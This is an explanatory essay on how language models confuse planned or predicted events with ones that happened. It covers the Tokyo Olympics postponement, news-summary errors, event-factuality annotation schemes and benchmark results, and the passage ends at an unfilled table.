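# Teaching language models to separate anticipated events from events that happened

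## The error and the language needed to describe it

Language models learn from large amounts of text how a passage is likely to continue. Much of that text concerns events that had not yet happened when it was written, such as elections, product launches, court hearings and cup finals. Models sometimes report such an event as though it had taken place. They also make the opposite mistake, treating an event that did take place as still to come or as an invention. Both mistakes concern event status, which means whether an event is planned, predicted, under way, completed, postponed or cancelled, as far as the given evidence shows at a given date.

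The original plan for the Tokyo Olympics was about as firm as plans get, but it failed. On 24 July 2019, a year before the planned opening, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) published an article that ended by stating flatly that Tokyo "will host" the Games from 24 July to 9 August 2020. After the pandemic began, the IOC and the Tokyo organisers issued the *Joint Statement from the International Olympic Committee*, dated 24 March 2020, in which the IOC's president and Japan's prime minister concluded that the Games had to move to a date after 2020 but no later than summer 2021. The organisers then chose 23 July to 8 August 2021, as Binner reported in *New Tokyo 2020 Olympic dates will be 23 July to 8 August*. The new plan held, and the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Opening Ceremony of the Games of the XXXII Olympiad (Tokyo 2020)* (2021) records the prime minister's attendance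 at the ceremony on 23 July 2021.

Suppose a reader has only the 2019 article. In 2019, that reader can say that the Games are due to open on 24 July 2020. The reader can also say that the organisers have sold more than 3.2 million tickets, because the IOC reported the sales as done. In August 2020, the reader can still say that the tickets were sold, but can say only that the opening was planned for 24 July. A reader who sees "will host", checks the date and writes that the Games opened last month has made the error.

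A reader with newer documents can do better. By mid-July 2020, the IOC's *With one year to go, Tokyo 2020 confirms all venues* (2020) had given 23 July 2021 as the opening day, so a reader in August 2020 could say that the Games had been postponed and were planned to open on that date.

| Date of the question | What the July 2019 article alone supports | What everything published by then supports |
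|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2019 | The Games are due to open on 24 July 2020 | The same |
| 25 March 2020 | In July 2019, the Games were due to open on 24 July 2020 | The Games will not open in 2020; the new deadline is summer 2021 |
| 15 August 2020 | No change | The Games are due to open on 23 July 2021 |
| Today | No change | The Games opened on 23 July 2021 |

The middle column does not improve, however long the reader waits. The reader can still guess. Most Olympics that are a year away do open on time, so someone who changed every "will host" to "hosted" would be wrong only when a plan fell through. This is a large part of why the error is hard to notice.

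### False occurrence and missed occurrence

An *anticipated event* is one that the evidence shows only as planned, scheduled, predicted or expected. A *realised event* is one that the evidence shows took place. A *false occurrence* is the error of stating or implying that an event took place when the evidence shows only that it was anticipated, or shows that it was cancelled.

In January 2025, Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software, reported an anticipated event as one that had happened. The software condenses news alerts into a single line. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes how it summarised a story about Littler winning a semi-final on a Thursday night. On Friday 3 January, users of the BBC News app read that Littler had "won PDC World Championship", though the final was not until that evening. The BBC complained to Apple that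 day, as AppleInsider reported in *Apple Intelligence summaries are still screwing up headlines*. The alert was wrong to report a win whether or not Littler went on to win, because nobody could have known the result when it went out. In a summary for users of the BBC's sport app, the software correctly treated the final as still to come but got a different story wrong.

Willison (2024) relays a similar, earlier case, in which the same feature turned a headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". A warrant permits an arrest but is not evidence that one happened. Willison believes the summaries came from a small model running on the phone, so these two cases show that the error happens but provide very little evidence of how often larger or newer models make it.

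A *missed occurrence* is the error of treating an event as still to come, uncertain or invented when the evidence shows that it happened. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it and that Earp had probably confused it with the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award. Earp then pasted in a *New York Times* passage that mentioned Machado's Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and recommended a correction.

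The Tokyo Games illustrate both errors. "The Games opened on 24 July 2020" is a false occurrence whenever it is written. "The Games are due to open on 23 July 2021" was correct in August 2020, but it is a missed occurrence if someone writes it today with access to the record of the ceremony.

A grading rule in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for answers that must respect a cutoff date. An answer may state that an event was planned, announced or expected if people could have known this by the cutoff, but it may not state that the event has opened or concluded, or that somebody has won, if that happened later. The rule also covers a different error, temporal leakage, in which a model uses information from after the date it was supposed to treat as the limit of its knowledge. For example, if a model told to answer as of August 2020 replies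 that the Games opened on 23 July 2021, the statement is true but wrong for the task.

### Four dates

People who disagree about whether an answer was wrong often have different dates in mind. Four dates need to be kept separate.

The event's date is when the event happens, and for an anticipated event it is only a planned date, which can move. The document date is when an author wrote or published a text. The reference date is the date that counts as "now" for a question and its answer. The knowledge cutoff belongs to a model: it is the date after which the model's training text contains little or nothing. For a question about Tokyo that somebody puts on 15 August 2020, with the IOC's article as the only evidence, the order is:

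24 July 2019 (document date) → 24 July 2020 (planned opening) → 15 August 2020 (reference date) → 23 July 2021 (actual opening)

The knowledge cutoff can fall anywhere on this line. If it falls in December 2019, the model's training text describes the opening only as a plan for July 2020. If it falls in December 2021, the training text includes reports of the real opening, along with years of older articles that give the wrong date.

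Sometimes the date when the public could first know of the event also matters. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, has a fact-checking step that determines a "Realization Date", the day the latest detail in a text became public knowledge. This is the day of the event for a televised ceremony, but it could be months after the signing for a secret merger agreement. An outsider who wrote during those months that the companies had signed would be asserting something true without evidence.

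The "will" in the IOC's article places the Games after 24 July 2019, because the tense of a main verb normally counts from the time of writing. It doesn't establish whether they fall before or after 15 August 2020. Once the planned date has passed, "will host" is compatible with Games that took place, Games that moved and Games that never happened. Phrases such as "next year" also become misleading as time passes. In the 2019 article, weightlifting is to take place at a certain hall "next year", meaning 2020. A reader in August 2020 who counted from the date of reading would wrongly take this to mean 2021, which happens to be the year the Games took place.

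### How language marks event status

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) explains tense as, roughly, reference to when events take place, and aspect as concerning their internal structure, such as whether an action is complete or ongoing. English grammar marks the past fairly clearly but the future rather poorly. For example, "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow" uses a present-tense verb to describe a future event. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a sentence that begins "In 2025 there is", which may describe the present or go on to mention a future election.

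The philosopher Hans Reichenbach analysed tenses with three points: the time of speech, the time of the event, and a "reference time", the standpoint from which the speaker views the event. (This reference time is part of a sentence's meaning and differs from the reference date of a question.) In "Sam worked", the event and the standpoint are both before the time of speech. In "Sam had worked", the event is before a standpoint that is itself in the past. In a written text, the time of speech is the document date. The scheme doesn't include the time of reading, so someone who opens the document a year later cannot learn from its tenses what has happened since.

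The past tense does not prove that an event happened either. On 23 July 2020, Tarrant and Tomoshige (2020) wrote in *Tokyo marks one year to go until Olympics... again* that the Olympics "were due to begin on Friday". The verb is in the past tense and the sentence names a day, but the Games did not open that day. Aspect can mislead too, since "was building a house" does not imply that anybody finished it.

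An event's status has to be judged by the evidence available at a given date. In Arthur Prior's temporal logic, "it will be the case that *p*" is true at a time *t* exactly when *p* is true at some later time. By that definition, the IOC's 2019 sentence was false on the day it was published, because no Games took place on the dates it gave. Yet it reported the schedule correctly, and anyone summarising it in 2019 should have repeated it. A grader that went by eventual outcomes would count careful summaries as errors whenever a plan later collapsed.

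Other words do more than tense to show whether something happened. Linguists call an expression veridical if it guarantees that the clause it introduces is true. "Managed to" is the standard example. "The organisers managed to open the Games" guarantees that the Games opened, and "did not manage to" guarantees that they did not. Karttunen (2012), in *Simple and Phrasal Implicatives*, calls such verbs two-way implicatives because they show whether the event happened in both positive and negative sentences. "Fail to" is also two-way, with the results reversed.

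"Plans to" doesn't tell the reader whether the planned event happened. *Karttunen 1971*, an online summary of Karttunen's earlier work, puts "hope", "want" and "intend" in a class of verbs that carry no guarantee about the event, and "plan" behaves the same way. For example, the sentence "The organisers planned to open the Games in July 2020" is still true, even though the Games were postponed to 2021.

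"Was about to" is easier to misread. The linguist Kuteva distinguishes the proximative, which marks the phase just before an event begins, from the avertive, which marks an event that was on the verge of happening but did not happen. Some languages have a grammatical form for the avertive. English "was about to" describes only the phase beforehand, but people use it so often for things that fell through that many readers will assume the event didn't happen. "Tokyo was about to host the Games" could precede an account of the opening or of a cancellation.

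These expressions also combine, and a reader has to interpret them from the outside in. In Karttunen's example, "Kim almost failed to remember to eat breakfast", "almost" means that Kim did not fail to remember, so Kim remembered, and remembering to eat means that Kim ate. Without "almost", the sentence means that Kim did not eat breakfast. A system that looks for the words "eat" and "breakfast" will get the same result for both sentences.

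Often a phrase only hints at the outcome. "Did not prevent her from visiting" suggests a visit, but Karttunen shows that a writer can add "but she never did" without contradiction. Similarly, lacking the opportunity to do something rules the act out, but having the opportunity doesn't establish that the act happened. A summary that states the suggested event as fact contains a false occurrence, even though most human readers would have drawn the same conclusion.

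Modal verbs such as "may", "should" and "must" express possibility, advice or necessity, usually without asserting that the event has happened. For example, the March 2020 statement that the Games "must be rescheduled" announced a decision to move them but did not set a new date. Reporting verbs differ in what they commit the writer to. A journalist who writes "the minister said the bridge had opened" is committed only to the minister having said so. Writing "the minister realised that the bridge had opened" also commits the journalist to the bridge having opened. Linguists call verbs like "realise" factive.

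Names have no tense. The IOC and the Japanese organisers agreed to keep the name Tokyo 2020 for the postponed Games, so the event's most common name contains a year in which it did not take place.

### Where the error can arise

Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In retrieval, a program searches for documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model itself.

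The error can come from misreading a text. In that case the document contains enough information to tell whether an event happened, but the model's output gets it wrong, as with Littler's semi-final. The error need not involve the date or the model's general knowledge.

The error can also come from remembering coverage written before the event. Big events attract years of previews, and a model that learned from them in pre-training may report the plan as the outcome. If the event happened after the knowledge cutoff, the model may instead deny that it happened, because it has no trace of the outcome.

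The remaining source is mistaking the present date. A model that isn't given the date can only infer it from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model assumes tends to be near the end of its training data, but people keep using models long after that. A model that assumes it is 2024 will treat a vote due in 2025 as upcoming, even if the person asking is reading the results. A model that assumes too late a date would treat pending events as finished.

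These sources of error need different fixes, and a single wrong answer seldom shows which one caused it. Earp thinks the recency of Machado's prize is essential to explaining the error, which suggests a problem with memory or the date. But the model still rejected the newspaper passage when it was in the conversation. One could test these causes separately by first stating today's date and then, in a fresh conversation, supplying only the article. Earp's exchange covers only part of the second test because the article came after the model had committed to an answer. The model's next denial was firmer than the one before.

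## Marking in a text whether an event happened

Researchers have been labelling events in news text since the early 2000s, and their guidelines are the closest thing to an existing definition of event status. Most of them were labelling a related property, event factuality, which is the degree to which a text presents an event as having happened, as possible or as not having happened. The two properties can differ for future events, since a newspaper can present next Friday's summit as completely certain before it has happened. Datasets differ in how their annotators treated confident sentences about the future, so anyone who wants to reuse one against false occurrences needs to check how it labels them.

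An annotator has to decide what counts as an event, whose view of it to record, how certain that view is, whether it is affirmative or negative, and when the event takes place.

### Events and times: TimeML and TimeBank

TimeML is a markup language for events and times, and TimeBank is a collection of news articles that annotators marked up in it. In *TimeBank 1.2 Documentation*, Pustejovsky, Littman and colleagues (2006) count 7,935 events in 183 articles totalling about 61,000 words. Annotators mark a word as an event if they can place what it describes in time or order it against something else. The formal specification, *TimeML*, includes states only if they are temporary or the text ties them to a time. Most events are verbs, but nouns qualify too, and the specification gives the example of "crash" in "killed by the crash". Nouns matter here because a cancelled event often has no verb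 of its own, as in "the summit was cancelled", where the verb describes the cancelling.

Annotators give each event a record of its tense, aspect, modality (a word such as "might") and polarity (affirmed or negated). Sometimes one word needs two records. In "John taught on Monday but not on Tuesday", "taught" refers to two lessons, only one of which took place. Time links place an event before, during or after a date or another event. Annotators convert expressions such as "today" into calendar dates by counting from the article's own date. They can't do this for a sentence with no article date, so *TimeML Update* (2003) leaves the year and week blank in the value for "Monday" when it tags the isolated sentence "John might teach on Monday".

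A subordination link connects a verb such as "expect" to the event that depends on it, and records whether the dependent event is, for example, merely possible, reported or presupposed. TimeBank therefore contains most of the information a reader needs to work out whether something happened, but it doesn't record the answer. *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) illustrates this with a sentence about fire inspections of the British royal family's quarters. If the family "will continue to allow" inspections, there have been inspections. If it "will continue to refuse to allow" them, there have been none, and if it "may refuse to allow" them, a reader can't tell whether there have been any. TimeBank's annotators tag each of these verbs separately, so the reader still has to combine the tags.

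### Whose commitment, and how firm: FactBank

FactBank's labels record whether an event happened according to a particular source. The sources are the text's author and anyone whose statements or beliefs the author reports. In Saurí and Pustejovsky's example, an article reports that the newspaper *Izvestiya* said the G-7 leaders pretended everything was fine in Russia's economy. The leaders present the claim that everything was fine as fact, *Izvestiya* presents it as false, and the article's author takes no position. FactBank has a separate label for each of the three. It covers all of TimeBank plus 25 more articles, for a total of 208 documents and 8,837 events.

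A label has a part for certainty and a part for polarity:

| Label | How the source presents the event |
|---|---|
| CT+, PR+, PS+ | Certainly, probably or possibly happening |
| CT−, PR−, PS− | Certainly, probably or possibly not happening |
| CTu | The source knows whether it happened, but the sentence doesn't reveal the answer ("John knows whether Mary came") |
| Uu | The source doesn't know or doesn't commit |

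Annotators could also choose "probable" or "possible" with unknown polarity, or mark an event as impossible to judge. To choose between the main labels, they tested which continuations of the sentence made sense. "Iraq has agreed to allow Soviets in Kuwait to leave" can continue with either the Soviets catching a plane the next morning or most of them deciding to stay, so the leaving is Uu. A statement that somebody "probably died" is compatible with the possibility that he survived, but not with a statement that he probably survived, so the death is PR+.

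In *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, Saurí (2008) told annotators to treat all sources as equally reliable and to judge each event from its own sentence alone. The one-sentence rule makes labels easier to reproduce, but annotators must ignore anything the next sentence reveals. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (2018) gives two examples containing the same sentence, in which a passer-by calls the police to report a body. In the second, the next sentence adds that the line was busy, so the report never got through.

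Saurí and Pustejovsky found good agreement between annotators, measured with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.88 for finding the words that introduce a source, 0.95 for identifying the source and 0.82 for choosing the label. (The catalogue entry for the released corpus, Sauri and Pustejovsky's *FactBank 1.0* (2009), gives 0.81.) In a sample of the disagreements over labels, about two thirds came from ambiguous sentences. However, the annotators were linguistics students, and their agreement shows only that they applied the rules consistently, not that the rules suit another purpose.

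Saurí's label CT+ (certain and positive) can apply to future events as well as to events that happened. For the future tense, she instructs annotators to ask whether the source commits to the event "as a fact in the future". Her example, "A lawsuit in Germany will seek a criminal prosecution", gets CT+, and so would a report that the lawsuit had already sought one. Similarly, the IOC's 2019 statement that Tokyo "will host" the Games would get the same label as a report of the opening ceremony two years later. The label correctly records what the IOC committed itself to, but a model trained to read CT+ as "happened" would learn to treat anticipated events as if they had already happened.

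Small changes of wording can also change the label. Events that somebody plans, promises or orders get Uu, so "the organisers will open the summit on Friday" produces CT+ while "the organisers plan to open the summit on Friday" produces Uu, though both give a reader about the same evidence. Nouns follow a different rule, because Saurí has annotators judge them only as of the present. A hoped-for diplomatic "solution" could be a counterfact now and a possibility later, and annotators had to mark it as a counterfact. Applied strictly, this rule means the noun "summit" in "The summit will open on Friday" is not yet a fact, even though the verb "open" is marked as certain.

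The guidelines are least consistent about "expect". They list it with "want" and "wish", whose dependent events get Uu. They also treat "it is expected that" as a sign of probability, which gives PR+, and elsewhere group "expect" with "think" and "believe", which introduce a source of their own. Saurí and Pustejovsky report that annotators often disagreed about sentences such as "He's expected to meet" an official, which don't say who expects the meeting. This wording is common in news previews, so a scheme for event status needs a clear rule for it.

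### A number instead of a label: UW and UDS-IH2

Two later datasets replaced the labels with a scale from −3 to 3. Online workers annotated both, but they answered different questions for each, so the datasets are not interchangeable.

The first dataset, known as UW after the University of Washington, has over 13,000 events. Lee, Artzi and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Event Detection and Factuality Assessment with Non-Expert Supervision*. They asked workers how likely it was, according to the text's author, that an event "did or will happen". A rating of 3 meant it certainly did, −3 meant it certainly did not, and 0 meant the author was neutral. They averaged five ratings per event. To measure agreement, they compared the averages of separate groups of five workers, which correlated at 0.83. Because the question covers both past and future, an event that took place yesterday and one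 that the author confidently announces for tomorrow should both be rated near 3.

Many of the articles are also in FactBank, so Lee and colleagues could compare the two. Of the 1,898 shared events that FactBank's annotators had marked Uu from the author's viewpoint, 1,335 (70%) had an average worker rating that rounded to 2 or 3. In one sentence, embassies "were ordered to set up barriers". FactBank's rule for orders would make the setting up Uu, but the workers rated it 2.6. The wording of the question explains part of this, since an order makes it likely that something *will* happen. Readers may also treat an order almost as if it had been carried out. Either way, the ratings don't show whether the barriers were up when the article appeared.

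*Neural models of factuality* (Rudinger, White and Van Durme, 2018) introduced the second dataset, UDS-IH2, which used a stricter question. Annotators decided whether, according to the author, an event "has already happened or is currently happening", and rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 4. Rudinger and colleagues averaged the confidence ratings, multiplied by three quarters to fit the scale, and made the result negative if the answer was no, so a fully confident "no" is −3. The dataset covers 27,289 events and states, including earlier annotations made by the same method. On the new portion, pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. That is clearly below FactBank's 0.82, but the texts were also harder because they included blogs, emails and reviews.

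Under this question, anticipated events get negative scores. Events directly under "will" averaged −1.88, lower than those under "may" or "might", because annotators were judging whether the event had happened, and "will" makes it very clear that it hasn't yet. Events under "plan to" averaged −2.42 and those under "manage to" 2.78. This is the better of the two questions for spotting false occurrences, but an event that is still going ahead and one that has been called off can both score near −3.

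Merging the two datasets would be a mistake, even though their scales match, because they score future events differently. "The summit will open on Friday" should score close to 3 in UW and well below 0 in UDS-IH2. Rudinger and colleagues trained some of their models on both, along with FactBank and a fourth dataset, but they kept a separate final stage for each dataset, which can account for some of the difference. Even so, 12 of the 50 worst errors that one such model made on UDS-IH2 involved future events.

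### Time as a separate attribute, and the realis label

The fourth dataset is MEANTIME, from NewsReader, a European project on reconstructing storylines from news. *MEANTIME, the NewsReader Multilingual Event and Time Corpus*, by Minard, Speranza and colleagues, describes an event's factuality through several attributes, including time, certainty and polarity. Keeping time separate solves FactBank's main problem, because an event can be marked as certain and affirmed but also as future.

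MEANTIME is small, however. Six trained annotators labelled 2,096 English event mentions from the headlines and opening sentences of 120 Wikinews articles about aircraft makers, Apple, car companies and the stock market. Minard and colleagues give no agreement figure for the attributes. Researchers who reuse MEANTIME also tend to drop its best feature, the separate label for time. Rudinger and colleagues, for example, used a version that another team had converted to the −3 to 3 scale, which gives each event a single number and doesn't record time separately.

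A different tradition grew out of information extraction, in which programs fill databases from text. In ERE (Entities, Relations, Events), an annotation standard, and in the event tasks of the Text Analysis Conference, annotators give each event a "realis" label. *Actual* is for a particular event that took place, *Generic* is for events in general, as in "summits often fail", and *Other* is for the rest, including planned, hypothetical and negated events. NIST's *Event Argument Extraction* (2014) required systems to extract the participants in events in a form suitable for a knowledge base. An event that hasn't happened could introduce an error there whether it was planned, hypothetical or negated, so it makes sense to group these under one label.

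*A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* points out that schemes of this kind treat future events as non-actual simply because they have not happened. The paper's own scheme can still place them on the same timeline as past events. It treats when an event falls and whether it happened as separate questions, as does the label set at the end of this section.

### Four sentences under six schemes

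The table applies the published rules to four invented sentences. The event is the opening in the first two, the failure in the third and the summit itself in the fourth. The values for the two scales are estimates based on how annotators rated similar wording.

| Scheme | "The summit opened on Friday" | "The summit will open on Friday" | "Analysts expect the summit to fail" | "The summit, due on Friday, was cancelled" |
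|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeML | Past, affirmed, on Friday | Future, affirmed, on Friday | Depends on "expect", merely possible | A noun, affirmed; "cancelled" has its own record |
| FactBank, author's view | CT+ | CT+ | Uu or PR+ | CT− |
| UW | Near 3 | Near 3 | Moderately positive | Near −3 |
| UDS-IH2 | Near 3 | About −2 | Negative | Negative, if the noun gets a rating |
| MEANTIME | Past, certain, affirmed | Future, certain, affirmed | Future, uncertain, affirmed | Certain, negated |
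| Realis | Actual | Other | Other | Other |

FactBank and UW give a realised event and a scheduled one the same label. A dataset labelled this way can't be used to teach or test the difference, however large it is. UDS-IH2 and the realis label do separate the two, but they group a scheduled summit with a cancelled one. That may be enough for catching false claims that an event happened, since neither summit has taken place, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a summit is still planned.

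MEANTIME's attributes separate all four sentences. TimeML separates the first two by tense, but its attributes are misleading on the fourth. That sentence has a main verb in the past tense and no negative word, so a program that looked for past tense and affirmative polarity would find both. Only the meaning of "cancelled" shows that there was no summit.

The third sentence is difficult for any scheme to label because a summit that fails has still taken place. The analysts are predicting the failure, but they might be talking a month before the leaders meet or on the second day of the talks, so the status of the summit is unclear. Annotators need to label the summit and its failure separately.

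None of the six schemes accounts for the passing of time. In MEANTIME, "future" means after the text was written, so the label goes out of date just as the IOC's "will host" did.

### A label set for event status

For this task, a single label from the following list works better than a degree of certainty.

| Label | Use it when the text shows that |
|---|---|
| Planned | Someone with control over the event has scheduled, promised or ordered it |
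| Predicted | Someone without that control expects it, or the text calls it likely or possible |
| Under way | It has begun and not ended |
| Completed | It took place |
| Postponed | Someone has moved it from an earlier date, whether or not there is a new one |
| Cancelled | Someone called it off, or it did not happen for another reason |
| Unclear | None of the above can be established |

The opening on Friday is labelled "completed", though the summit may be "under way". The opening that "will" take place is "planned", assuming the organisers announced it. The failure that analysts expect is "predicted", and the last summit is "cancelled". The list omits FactBank's distinction between probable and possible events, because reporting either as having happened is the same error. An annotator can copy out the hedging words in case somebody later wants to study calibration.

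Beside each label, the annotator stores the source, the event's date as the text gives it, the document date and a "true as of" date. The last of these is the latest day for which the document supports the label. It usually equals the document date, but not always. If an article of 10 June mentions only that the summit was still on at the end of May, then "planned" is true as of 31 May. A later document adds a new row and never overwrites the old one. The Tokyo opening would have these rows, among others:

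| Label | Event date in the text | Document date | True as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 24 July 2020 | 24 July 2019 | 24 July 2019 |
| Postponed | By summer 2021 | 24 March 2020 | 24 March 2020 |
| Completed | 23 July 2021 | 23 July 2021 | 23 July 2021 |

The answer to a question comes from the latest row that is true as of the reference date or earlier and whose document had appeared by then. If that row is marked "planned" and the event date has passed, the outcome is unknown.

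Lee and colleagues (2015) paid 2 cents per factuality judgement and collected five judgements per event, so each event cost 10 cents to label. Finding the events cost another 2.5 cents for each word that workers checked. Labelling costs were similar in a larger, more recent project. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) put a 15% saving at about $2,500 for 112,276 events, which implies a full price of about 15 cents per event.

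Annotators need to read the whole document to separate planned, postponed and cancelled events, since a cancellation may come three paragraphs after the announcement, but they don't need to answer another question. FactBank's documents average about 370 words and 42 events, so an annotator can label many events after one reading. Crowd workers who see one sentence at a time can't make these distinctions, and people who can will cost more than 2 cents a judgement.

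Labelling events from the view of each source, as well as the author's, adds substantial work. FactBank's team needed two preliminary rounds of annotation to identify the sources, and each additional source means another label for the same event. Li and colleagues count 13,460 labelled items in FactBank, against the 9,761 that Rudinger and colleagues used when they kept only the author's view. If additional sources account for the whole difference, they add about 38% to the labelling. Annotators would have less to label if they recorded a source only when the author reports an event without vouching for it, as in "the minister said the bridge had opened".

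Recording the document date costs almost nothing, because each document has only one and it usually comes with the file. The "true as of" date has to be checked for every event. At Lee and colleagues' prices, asking for it as a separate question would double the cost from 10 to 20 cents per event, or from $200 to $400 for 2,000 events. It should cost a good deal less if the document date is filled in automatically as the "true as of" date and annotators change it only where the text points to an earlier day.

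Nobody has measured how well annotators agree on this set of labels. They will most likely have trouble telling planned events from predicted ones, since "the summit is expected to open on Friday" can report an official schedule or a journalist's guess. If annotators can't separate the two in a trial round, merging the labels loses little information, because both describe anticipated events.

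## How well models read event status from a text

Researchers have tested language models on factuality labels like FactBank's and on the narrower question of whether an action described as in progress was completed. Neither test quite measures how well models read event status, and many of the best-known scores come from models that are well out of date.

### Labelling events as facts

MAVEN-FACT was the largest corpus of factuality labels when Li and colleagues released it in 2024. It applies five of FactBank's labels to 112,276 events in 4,480 documents. Li and colleagues describe CT+ events as ones that have already occurred, which is narrower than FactBank's definition. These events number 105,209, or 93.7% of the corpus. The rest are 3,874 possible events (PS+), 2,330 that certainly did not happen (CT−), 540 that possibly did not happen (PS−) and 323 whose status is unclear from the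 text (Uu).

A program that ignored the text and always answered "happened" would therefore be right about 94% of the time. It would also be useless for preventing false occurrences, because it would produce one wherever one was possible. Li and colleagues therefore scored models by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of events with that label that the model finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the five labels, so the 323 Uu events count as much as the 105,209 CT+ events.

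The program that always answers "happened" has a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 1 on CT+, which gives an F1 of about 0.968. It never uses the other four labels, so it scores zero on each. Its average F1 across the five labels is 0.968 ÷ 5, or about 19 on a scale of 100.

The best model Li and colleagues trained for the task, a classifier built on the small language model BERT, scored 47.6. GPT-4, given five worked examples and no further training, scored 40.2, or 42.8 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 17.9, or 15.1 with step-by-step reasoning, both worse than always answering "happened". Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 identified only 39% of the events that the text presents as not having happened.

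The averages are less reliable than they look because Li and colleagues tested the general-purpose models on a sample of 2,000 events, very few of which had the rarest labels. GPT-4's recall on PS− was 11.8% without step-by-step reasoning and 23.5% with it, which is consistent with 2 and 4 correct answers out of 17. All of the improvement in GPT-4's average, from 40.2 to 42.8, came from the two rarest labels, PS− and Uu. Its F1 on the "possible" label, the closest to "predicted", was 49.8 both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

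Li and colleagues also asked models to identify the words that showed an event's status, such as "might". GPT-4 scored an F1 of 19.5 on this task, compared with 45.4 for one of the trained classifiers. In more than a third of its errors on the task, GPT-4 still labeled the event's status correctly, so it could get the label right without identifying the words that supported it.

Li and colleagues assume that an event with a stated time should be a fact, which is risky for anyone concerned with scheduled events. The assumption mostly holds in articles about the past, such as the one in MAVEN-FACT about a 2014 bus bombing. It fails for news previews because scheduled events have stated times before they happen. For example, "The Games will open on 24 July 2020" gives an exact date, but the Games did not open that day.

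Models, like annotators, can be affected by the assumption that dated events have happened. Li and colleagues gave models each event's arguments, such as its time and participants, as extra input. One classifier's score rose from 47.1 to 49.3, while GPT-4's fell from 40.2 to 37.6. The experiment didn't test times separately from other details, so it is unknown how much of the classifier's gain came from dates. But a classifier that learned from MAVEN-FACT that dated events have happened would score better on that corpus and wrongly label upcoming matches in a fixture list as having happened.

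General-purpose models have now beaten the best trained classifier on FactBank, although Li and colleagues had concluded that such models were well behind. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) gave several models FactBank's rules with no examples and required them to name the source, the event and the label. DeepSeek's R1 reached an F1 of 72.0 over all sources, and OpenAI's o1 reached 78.9 for the author's view alone. The previous records, from a model trained on FactBank, were 69.5 and 76.6. Both R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

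The models beat the old record only when a small trained program first picked out the events. When they had to find the events themselves, their best scores were 66.1 and 73.2, both below the old record. Someone checking whether a summary wrongly says an event happened usually knows which event is in question, so the higher scores, obtained with the program's help, are probably the better guide.

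The models did much worse on sources inside the text, such as the minister in "the minister said the bridge had opened". R1 had the best F1 on these, at 25.3. Murzaku and Rambow sorted R1's mistakes, and most had little to do with event status. R1 got the source wrong in 123 cases, and in another 150 it missed an event or marked one that FactBank doesn't count. The remaining 53 were wrong labels, notably for future or uncommitted events. The errors closest to false occurrences in the study involved events like the buying in "Mary offered to buy an apple", which should be unknown but which models tended to call true or probable.

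Even a perfect score on FactBank wouldn't show that a model can tell anticipated events from events that happened, because FactBank's CT+ label (certain and positive) also covers future events that a source announces with certainty.

### Completion: "was building" and "built"

If some athletes were running, then they ran, because any part of a run is also running. But if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that the carpenter built one. Linguists call this difference the imperfective paradox, after the imperfective, a verb form that presents an action as ongoing without showing its end. Verbs with a built-in endpoint, such as "build a gazebo", are called telic, and those without one, such as "run", are called atelic.

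The linguist David Dowty used possible worlds to explain how "the carpenter was building a gazebo" can be true even if the gazebo was never finished. On his account, the sentence is true if the carpenter finishes the gazebo in every world where events run their normal course without interruption, and the real world may not be one of those. Similarly, a schedule describes what will happen if nothing interferes. This puzzle, called the imperfective paradox, concerns events under way rather than planned ones, so tests of it show only by analogy whether models mistake planned events for events that happened.

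Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called ImperfectiveNLI to test whether models handle the difference correctly. For each of 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs, they wrote a sentence with and without an interruption, making 400 items. The model judged whether the simple past version ("built", "ran") was true, false or unknown. The researchers prompted it to act as a strict logician and use only the text. The table shows the range of accuracy across seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma.

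| Sentence | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "The carpenter was building a gazebo" | Unknown | 0–47% |
| "The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame" | False | 3–47% |
| "The athletes were running on the track" | True | 97–100% |
| "The athletes were running on the track, but it started to hail" | True | 85–98% |

In the first condition, six of the seven models wrongly said that the action was completed in 94 to 100% of cases, and Qwen2.5 did so in 53%. The near-perfect results on running are therefore not impressive, because a model that turned every "was doing" into "did" would also get all the running sentences right. It would get all the uninterrupted building sentences wrong, and the results of six models almost exactly match this pattern.

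Ma and Miyao rightly stress that the models inferred completion even when the sentence described an interruption, but the interruption did lower the average share of "true" answers across the seven models from 91% to 54%. Only Qwen2.5 failed to improve, going from 53% to 55%. The very low accuracies in the second row also reflect answers that were presumably "unknown". DeepSeek's model, for example, answered "false" 4% of the time and "true" 47% of the time, which leaves about half. A strict logician could defend answering "unknown", since the carpenter might have started again after the storm. The share of "true" answers is therefore the better measure for false occurrences, though a share of about half is still bad.

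Larger models did much better. Ma and Miyao ran the same test on five sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Wrongly "true", no interruption | Correctly "false", interrupted | Correctly "true", running |
|---|---|---|---|
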